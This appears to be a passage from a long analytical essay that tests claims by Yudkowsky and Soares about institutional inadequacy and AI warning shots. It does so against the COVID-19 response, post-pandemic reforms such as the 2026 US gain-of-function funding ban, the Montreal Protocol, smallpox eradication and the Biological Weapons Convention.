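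The CDC's test kit was faulty, and the FDA's rule kept hospitals and companies from freely using their own tests. Each fault would have done much less damage alone. The trouble in Yudkowsky's simplified research world also comes from two faults at once. Until other laboratories could verify their kits, only the CDC's laboratory could test patients in the United States. For about three weeks, health officials in most places could not tell whether the virus was spreading among people who had not travelled abroad.

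Events after February showed why the FDA had been cautious. GAO found that letting laboratories use tests before the FDA had reviewed them helped make more tests available. By September 2021 the agency had allowed this for 370 tests. The health department's inspector general concluded that the FDA had knowingly put availability first and that, as MedTech Dive reported, "poorly performing tests reached the market". Nobody knows how many of those tests laboratories used or how much harm they did.

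The HHS Office of Inspector General judges the CDC less harshly than Soares does. It notes that the CDC had a working test kit within two months of the genome's publication, which the CDC said was faster than it had managed for earlier diseases. That was a good result by the CDC's usual standards, but three weeks was too long to spend repairing the kit when infections were doubling every few days.

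South Korea shows that a government could do better with the same information. Reuters reported in March 2020 that Korean officials had called in diagnostic companies on January 27, asked them to develop tests and promised fast approval. The officials approved the first test on February 4, the day the FDA authorized the CDC's kit, and by the end of the month the country was testing thousands of people a day. The Korean government had learned from an earlier warning shot, an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015. A shortage of tests had hampered its response to that outbreak, and it created its emergency approval process afterward.

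Britain, by contrast, had a reliable test in January 2020 but so little coordinated laboratory capacity that it halted widespread community testing by March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). The retired judge Heather Hallett chaired the public inquiry, which published the report in November. Looser FDA rules in the United States would therefore not have solved the whole problem, because somebody also had to organise laboratories that could process tests in large numbers.

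### Two years to say "airborne"

People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles of many sizes. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, so distance and handwashing should protect people well against them. Fine aerosols can hang in a room for hours, so people need ventilation and well-fitting masks to protect themselves. Health agencies assumed in early 2020 that COVID-19 spread mainly by droplets, and they took until 2021 to say plainly that it also spread by aerosols.

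At a press conference on February 11, 2020, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) said the virus was airborne, then took it back, explaining that he had "used the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts this slip and the WHO's March 28 message that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". By then there was already contrary evidence from a choir that had sung Bach's *St John Passion* in Amsterdam earlier that month. Soon after the performance, 102 of its 130 members fell ill and four people died. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* argues that droplets alone could not explain this outbreak, and that the agencies should have investigated how the virus spread instead of assuming they knew.

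*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes how the WHO and the CDC changed their positions on airborne spread. The WHO first conceded that it was possible but unlikely. In November 2020 the WHO began to promote ventilation, which helps only against airborne infection, without saying why. On April 30, 2021, it said aerosols were important but avoided the word "airborne", and in December 2021 it used that word clearly on one page of its website. The CDC posted an acceptance of airborne spread in September 2020, removed it three days later, and acknowledged aerosols again in May 2021. Neither agency drew attention to its change of mind. *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Nogrady, 2024) reports that Soumya Swaminathan, who had been the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022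 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence then available.

Because of this mistake, institutions bought plastic screens and disinfected surfaces, measures that do little against aerosols, when they could have opened windows or moved activities outdoors. The mistake also harmed hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in *We coped, but only just* (2026) that the first infection-control guidance was flawed because it was based on the assumption that the virus spread by contact and did not take account of aerosols.

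Jimenez and colleagues trace the error to 1910, when Charles Chapin, an American public health official fighting the old belief that foul air caused disease, argued that infections hardly ever travelled through the air. He was right about many of them, and his view became dogma. For about fifty years, specialists thought airborne spread was negligible for every major respiratory disease, until researchers showed in 1962 that tuberculosis spread that way. Even then, most accepted it only for diseases that clearly infected people in another room. Jimenez and colleagues add that institutions may have been slow partly because better masks and ventilation cost money, and because people in charge tend to resist correction by outsiders. Several of these researchers had campaigned for the WHO to change its position, so they were not neutral judges of why it resisted, but the dates are public record.

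The failure to recognise airborne transmission is better evidence for civilizational inadequacy than the testing failure, because it lasted far longer and involved agencies on two continents. It also partly answers the modesty objection. Most of the people who were right came from outside infection control, including physicists and engineers, and anyone who deferred to the recognised authority in 2020 got worse advice. But those outsiders were specialists in how particles move through air, and a member of the public would have had to know that this was the relevant expertise.

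### Vaccines in eleven months

The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccines usually take 10 to 20 years to develop and approve, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. Within a year of its first case, Britain had developed the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine and authorized two others, and it gave about 132 million doses in 2021.

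Government money played a large part in how quickly vaccines arrived. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because it loses the money if the vaccine fails. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, paid companies to manufacture doses during trials. In July the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized the vaccine. Advance purchases removed the kind of financial obstacle that had stopped Fresenius from seeking approval for Omegaven.

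Warp Speed also backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. The programme needed only one vaccine to work, and its designers chose different technologies so that a problem with one would not stop them all. Sanofi's vaccine produced a weak immune response in older people and fell far behind, and AstraZeneca's never received American authorization, but the programme still succeeded.

A pessimist can reply that eleven months was still too slow. Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine by January 13, so nearly all of the delay came from testing and production, while people were dying. Some researchers wanted to speed up testing by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. That might have saved lives, but the large conventional trials gave regulators strong evidence that the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed that evidence many times faster than usual.

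Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) modelled 185 countries and put the number at 19.8 million in that year. It also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) put the number at only 2.5 million over a longer period. The results differ so much because modellers have to assume how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of those would have died. For England, Hallett cites an estimate of almost 450,000 lives saved among people aged 25 or over by March 2023. Even 2.5 million lives saved worldwide would make vaccination one of the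 most useful things governments did in the pandemic.

### The RECOVERY trial

In March 2020 doctors were giving COVID-19 patients many drugs without knowing which helped, and most early trials were too small to find out. The RECOVERY trial, run from the University of Oxford, enrolled its first patient on March 19 and was simple enough for overworked wards to take part. Staff at about 175 British hospitals asked patients for consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. Organisers could drop a drug that failed and add a new one without starting another trial. By early June more than 11,500 patients had enrolled.

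One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. The trial compared 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who received usual care. Of those on ventilators, 29 percent died with the drug and 41 percent without it. Among patients receiving oxygen but not on a ventilator, the figures were 23 and 26 percent. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. A study of a few hundred people could easily have missed the smaller effect, or that the drug helped only the sicker patients.

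The researchers announced the result on June 16, and the National Health Service told doctors the same day to use dexamethasone. RECOVERY had by then also found that hydroxychloroquine, which several governments were promoting, did not reduce deaths. Hallett cites an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021.

RECOVERY produced a usable answer in about three months, whereas Omegaven took fourteen years to win approval. RECOVERY had an enormous supply of patients, but it also had a single national health service and officials who pressed hospitals to join one large trial rather than run dozens of small ones.

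### One threat, very different results

The British state, which hosted RECOVERY, handled much of the rest of the pandemic badly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), called the four UK governments' response "too little, too late". The governments failed to see how urgent the threat was, partly because the health department had given misleading assurances and many people believed the country was well prepared. Ministers introduced voluntary restrictions on March 16 and a mandatory lockdown on March 23. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that faster action before then might have made it shorter or unnecessary.

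The Inquiry's best-known figure is that an earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the Inquiry's summary made a model's output sound too certain. In the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures began a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths cannot be attributed to the timing of the lockdown alone. The regulator did not dispute the conclusion that ministers acted too late.

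Later findings concern competence more than timing. McKeon (2026) reports in *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds* that the Inquiry found the government had wasted £10 billion on protective equipment, and heard an official estimate that the government lost £256 million to fraud. The Inquiry also called the priority lane for favoured suppliers "misguided", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026). Marsden (2026) writes in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* that social care was an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic, and that the health secretary's claim to have thrown a protective ring around care homes was unfounded.

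Critics disagree about whether the government should have done more and acted sooner. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that British statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the measures against it. The Inquiry rejects the view that the first lockdown was wrong, but agrees that governments gave too little thought to the harm lockdowns would do, especially to children. Both describe officials who made huge decisions without weighing them properly.

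Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, can be compared between countries regardless of how much each one tested. The WHO estimated about 14.9 million worldwide for 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported. Peru had roughly 440 excess deaths a year for every 100,000 people, the United States 140 and the United Kingdom 110. In Australia, New Zealand and Japan, fewer people died than in a normal year.

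Policy explains only part of these differences. Australia and New Zealand could close their borders more easily than most countries, and Peru had crowded housing and too little medical oxygen. But Japan has one of the world's oldest populations and very dense cities, and it never imposed a legally binding lockdown. Its excess deaths rose sharply in 2022, after most people there had been able to get vaccinated. In the pandemic's first two years, excess deaths in rich countries ranged from none to hundreds of thousands.

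Experts had not foreseen which countries would do well. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking of preparedness published in 2019, put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that such rankings did not predict infection rates, but that countries whose people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections. Plans and expert staff may likewise be a poor guide to how ready institutions are for AI.

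### Willing but late

The pandemic is strong evidence against the claim that "institutions will fail" if that means governments will not make large sacrifices to prevent a disaster. Within weeks, governments closed schools, shops and borders, which most politicians would have called unthinkable in January 2020. On March 27, President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate had passed by 96 votes to 0. Warp Speed and the British vaccine programme spent billions on products that might not have worked.

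But this willingness came late. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, reported in May 2021 that February 2020 had been "a lost month". The WHO had declared its highest level of alarm on January 30, but many governments waited to see what would happen and acted only once hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing. Countries that reacted late could still bring infections down, though the delay did terrible harm. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to get a second chance with a superintelligence, so for them a government that acts only after seeing the damage is hardly better than one that never acts.

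Governments' skill was more uneven. They did best where scientists already knew most of what they needed. Hallett credits the vaccines partly to decades of earlier research, and RECOVERY tested existing drugs. Public money and fast regulators turned that knowledge into vaccines and treatments. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to align a superintelligence, so an alignment program modeled on Operation Warp Speed would have much less to build on. Halting AI development would be more like imposing a lockdown, because officials would have to decide early and get millions of people, or at least several governments and companies, to comply.

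The record fits Soares's picture of a generally incompetent world poorly. In the earlier worked example, competent institutions solved each problem 90 percent of the time and incompetent ones 20 percent. Take four of the tasks here: early testing and airborne transmission, which went badly, and vaccines and RECOVERY, which went well. Competent institutions would succeed at exactly two of the four only 5 percent of the time, and incompetent ones 15 percent. If each task were an independent coin toss, the chance would be 38 percent. Four hand-picked tasks cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that competence depends heavily on the task, even within one government. Compared with a uniform success rate with the same average, such variation makes survival less likely if everything on Soares's list must go right, and more likely if one good safeguard would be enough.

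## What was done after COVID-19 to prevent another pandemic

Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will frighten governments into acting before something worse happens. COVID-19 tests that hope, because it killed millions of people and nobody could overlook it. If institutions learn from disasters, they should have spent the following years making another pandemic less likely.

### Two predictions about alarm

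Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing. Each student looked to the others for a sign that it was all right to worry, and saw people trying to look calm.

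A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving the building.

Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would do this for AGI until somebody had actually built one. The people closest to a new technology often misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence, two gave tentative answers. He concluded that experts would still be arguing about the signs when AGI was almost finished.

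That argument concerns signs that a technology is close. The essay has a separate principle for disasters, the "law of continued failure". Yudkowsky argues that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit numbers will not become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn that lesson would not have made the mistake. He allows an exception for systems that do most things right and fail at only one or two steps. South Korea, which fixed its approval process for tests after the 2015 MERS outbreak, may be one of these. The law is hard to refute because people can usually tell only afterwards how many steps an institution was getting wrong.

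In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argues that governments would respond badly even once people were alarmed. COVID-19 is a much better test of this claim than of whether people will recognise AGI before it arrives, since by March 2020 almost everyone agreed that there was a pandemic.

### Why Soares chose gain-of-function research

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines gain-of-function research as work that alters infectious agents or toxins so that they cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. In 2011, for example, two laboratories modified H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such work helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines in advance. Opponents fear that an accident could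 start a pandemic.

In early 2021 Soares advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as a practice run. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, it would not manage to coordinate on AI. The ban should be far easier than coordinating on AI. Governments fund much of the research and can stop, and only a few researchers have a strong interest in continuing it. AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to continue, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. By October 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

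Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but his argument does not depend on the answer, because even a natural pandemic shows how much damage an engineered virus might do. The disagreement did matter politically. People who blamed a laboratory thought the pandemic proved the need for a ban, while people who blamed the wildlife trade could reply that it proved more research on viruses was needed.

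### From a pause to a ban

The United States had already restricted gain-of-function research once. In 2014 dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and another CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a flu sample with H5N1. Nobody died, but that October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017, and officials began reviewing risky projects case by case, as they were still doing when COVID-19 arrived.

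In May 2024, the Biden administration announced stricter rules for pathogen research, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, the rules greatly increased the number of pathogens and types of experiment that needed review. The day before they were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace them within 120 days. The NIH then announced that it would stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest, according to a notice reproduced in the University of Maine's *Research compliance*.

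The deadline for the new rules passed in early September 2025. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The White House approved the rules on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that is likely enough to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result. The seven include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it more resistant to drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

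Scientists must decide whether their own proposals fall under the ban and confirm the answer in writing, although they have an obvious interest in answering no. Their institutions must also certify the answer. A single independent board reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

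The ban covers only research that the federal government pays for. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law. Designing a pathogen purely on a computer is still allowed, unless foreign entities of concern are involved. Other countries are encouraged, but not required, to stop.

Some scientists who wanted tighter rules dislike the new policy. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, told reporters that it could turn out too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, an odd target for pandemic prevention because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should fund safer laboratories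 and training rather than prohibit research that might help detect or treat disease.

Those projects were still on hold in the autumn because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) paused them until the agency issued detailed guidance, which was due by November 17. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, did not yet include the guidance.

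"Approximately nothing" therefore no longer fairly describes US policy. One commenter on Soares's post had asked whether restrictions within the next year would change his estimate of how much a warning shot helps. The suspension came after two and a half years and the ban after almost four. But both are US measures, and Soares was asking for a global ban.

A few laboratory accidents in 2014 led to a pause within months, but nothing as strict followed COVID-19 for five years, even though it killed millions. The accidents were small, but nobody disputed that they had happened in laboratories. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that several possible AI warnings have already failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening. An AI accident that investigators could trace to a particular model might change policy faster than a much larger disaster with a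 disputed cause.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

Countries that join the agreement will have to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, strengthen their health systems, and cooperate on research, manufacturing and supplies. Many of these duties apply only as far as a country's laws and resources allow, and there are no penalties for breaking them. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations, and it does not ban gain-of-function research.

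Negotiators postponed the hardest question, which was what countries should get in return for sharing samples of a new pathogen. Vaccine makers need those samples quickly, but a poor country that shares them may find that richer countries have bought all the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason, and the WHO's members took four years to agree on a system for sharing pandemic influenza viruses and the benefits from them.

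The 2025 agreement outlines a similar bargain for other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they were producing, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators were supposed to settle the details in an annex by May 2026. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts the annex, and 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. At the start of 2026, negotiators still disagreed about the annex, so no country had ratified the agreement.

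The United States will not be among the first, because on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump gave notice that it would leave the WHO and ended its part in the negotiations. The withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. The WHO lost one of its largest funders, which had also financed much of the world's COVID-19 vaccine development.

World Health Organization members had more success with a smaller reform. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, and added an alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. Amending rules that countries already accepted was easier than agreeing on how to share scarce vaccines. Governments writing rules for AI would have to divide much larger benefits, and they have no equally established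 set of rules to amend.

### Spending before and after

Governments spent heavily on fighting COVID-19 and much less on preparing for the next pandemic. Before COVID-19, preparedness received less than 1 percent of international health aid, or roughly $400 million in 2019. A 2023 study in *The Lancet Global Health* found that in 2020 and 2021 donors gave poorer countries $1.8 billion for preparedness and $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19. Annual preparedness aid had therefore roughly doubled, but an expert panel convened for the G20 had recommended an extra $15 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022 to help close that gap, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants.

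The CDC's main preparedness grant to US state and local health departments rose from $675 million in fiscal year 2019 to $735 million in 2023, but after inflation it was worth about 8 percent less than before the pandemic. Congress had provided more than $900 million for the grant in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, then let it shrink for most of the next two decades.

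In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats. Congress did not approve the request, which was less than 2 percent of the $4.6 trillion it had provided for COVID-19 relief. According to a commenter on Soares's post, an earlier proposal for $30 billion was also dropped from Biden's domestic spending bill. The commenter blamed a lack of public pressure, and thought the administration could have kept the money in the bill by pushing harder. Voters rarely reward politicians for preventing an outbreak, which is less visible to them than a relief cheque.

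In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the successful Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. Soares had complained in 2022 that governments neglected vaccine infrastructure while paying for dangerous research. The US government has since restricted that research, but it now neglects vaccine infrastructure more than it did in 2022.

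### How long a warning takes to work

Several people who replied to Soares thought he had given up too early. One, who worked on improving institutions, said activists normally allow six to ten years to win a major reform and expect many failures. A campaign to let Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices had taken eight years and $100 million. Another respondent, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, had found the government surprisingly easy to influence.

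Events soon gave them some support. In December 2022, about two months after Soares's post, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and restricted funding for risky pathogen research in countries of concern. The NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules, whose foundations are almost 50 years old (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The agency published the draft in August 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began.

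Screening orders for synthetic DNA may matter more than the funding ban. Companies make DNA to order, and someone could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus from one of them. NIH guidance issued in November 2026 requires NIH-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. That rule takes effect in July 2027, and older screening requirements apply until then, according to Harvard Medical School. Soares had allowed that biosecurity specialists might prefer a target other than gain-of-function research. Many of them do prefer measures like screening, though a rule for NIH-funded buyers is also far from global coordination.

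Other replies cited warnings that governments had handled better, including those about the Year 2000 computer bug and asteroids. One of Soares's defenders answered that AGI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have. On this view, the pandemic tested whether outside advisers could bring about such an improvement, and they could not. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the technical claim that aligning AGI is extraordinarily hard.

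Soares's inference from an easier problem to a harder one is also more reliable for failure than for success. If governments had never restricted a few dozen publicly funded projects, that would have been strong evidence that they could not restrain an industry worth trillions of dollars, but one government's eventual success is only weak evidence that they could.

The pandemic also did not determine what kind of response would follow. The administration that banned the research also left the WHO and cut vaccine development, largely because its supporters distrusted the scientists and agencies that had led the response to COVID-19. An AI disaster might likewise bring to power people who want strict controls, or convince a government that it must build more powerful systems before its rivals do. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning mostly activates ideas people already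 have. If so, campaigners who want a particular law should draft it and find supporters before an accident happens.

Preparation would also save time. The US banned funding for gain-of-function research six and a half years after the virus's genome was published. A reform that slow can still be useful against pandemics, which are decades apart on average. But frontier AI developers release stronger models every few months, so the same delay after an AI accident would leave the old rules in force through many generations of models.

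## Ozone, smallpox and the spread of nuclear weapons

In the pandemic, governments mostly reacted to harm they could already see. People who think the pessimists underrate institutions usually answer with older cases in which countries worked together to prevent a danger or end one for good. They most often cite the protection of the ozone layer, the eradication of smallpox, and the small number of countries that have nuclear weapons.

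### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction leaves it unchanged. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

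DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, ran newspaper advertisements in 1975 that called for more research and promised to stop production if the evidence showed harm. But Americans were buying fewer spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In 1980 producers and users of CFCs formed a lobby group to resist further rules. Uses other than spray cans kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its old peak.

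The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to little more than research. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In 1986 DuPont accepted the case for worldwide limits on CFCs and said it could have substitutes on sale in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies already faced rules at home, so they preferred a treaty that bound their European competitors too. On September 16, 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists did not confirm that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole until after the signing. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

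The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion through 2075 and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same analysis, the country would have gained more than $1 trillion by cutting its own CFCs even if nobody else had joined. That made ozone an easier problem than Yudkowsky's bad equilibria, in which no one benefits from acting alone.

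Other countries could still have stayed out and taken over the trade. To prevent this, the protocol barred members from buying CFCs from non-members and later from selling to them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1991 they also got money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays for projects that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains. China joined the protocol that year and India joined in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

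Some producers secretly kept making CFC-11 after production was supposed to have ended in 2010. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese factories using it to make insulating foam. Researchers used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen almost to their earlier level. The rise took about six years to detect, and investigators could locate the source only because there were stations downwind.

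Governments have been slow to fix that weakness. At their November 2026 meeting, they could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that lack them, or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol. Measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the protocol also controls, still don't match the emissions countries report. Existing stations are also disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Governments gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier rounds. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

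The protocol also has a loophole for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 percent typically leaks and find that production for this purpose is rising. If nothing changes, the ozone layer outside the tropics and polar regions could recover about seven years late.

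The ozone layer is recovering. The last full UN assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if countries keep their current policies. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

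The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with peak ozone loss more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

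Ozone is therefore a counterexample to any claim that institutions always wait for disaster. Governments restricted a profitable product in response to a theoretical warning, and agreed on worldwide cuts before scientists had settled what was causing the hole. But the treaty came thirteen years after the warning, and companies stopped fighting it at about the time they could see a way to sell substitutes.

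### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home but kept importing cases from its neighbours. Members agreed in 1959, then provided so little money that the campaign progressed slowly for years. In 1967 the WHO began again with an annual budget of $2.4 million, which members had approved by a margin of two votes. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about two million of them.

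Donald Henderson, an American, ran the new programme, and the Soviet Union donated most of the vaccine, well over a billion doses. The two Cold War superpowers could cooperate more easily on smallpox than in most fields because both wanted to stop importing the disease, and neither lost anything when the other became safer.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak with too little vaccine to do that. He asked missionaries by radio where the cases were and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak ended even though he had vaccinated only a small share of the population. Searching for cases and vaccinating their contacts became the programme's main strategy. Workers carried a freeze-dried vaccine that stayed potent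 in tropical heat and a forked needle that let them vaccinate about four times as many people from each vial.

Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally, in October 1977. The following year, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England. The virus had almost certainly escaped from a laboratory there. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, after teams searched for remaining cases, and the WHO's members declared the world free of smallpox on May 8, 1980. The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967.

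The biology of smallpox made eradication much easier. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return. Most patients developed an obvious rash and infected few people before it appeared. A single vaccination protected people for years, left a scar that workers could check, and could often prevent illness if given within a few days of exposure. COVID-19, by contrast, spreads among animals, and people who feel well can pass it on.

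Campaigns against diseases that are harder to eradicate than smallpox have been less successful. The WHO launched a programme to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969. It began a polio campaign in 1988 and planned to finish by 2000, but the campaign was still going in 2025, partly because most people who carry polio have no symptoms. Smallpox eradication shows that rival governments can finish a long project, but they had an effective vaccine from the start. Edward Jenner had tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796.

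### The Biological Weapons Convention

While Soviet factories supplied vaccine for the campaign, Soviet military scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, yet it expanded its weapons programme at about the time it signed. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

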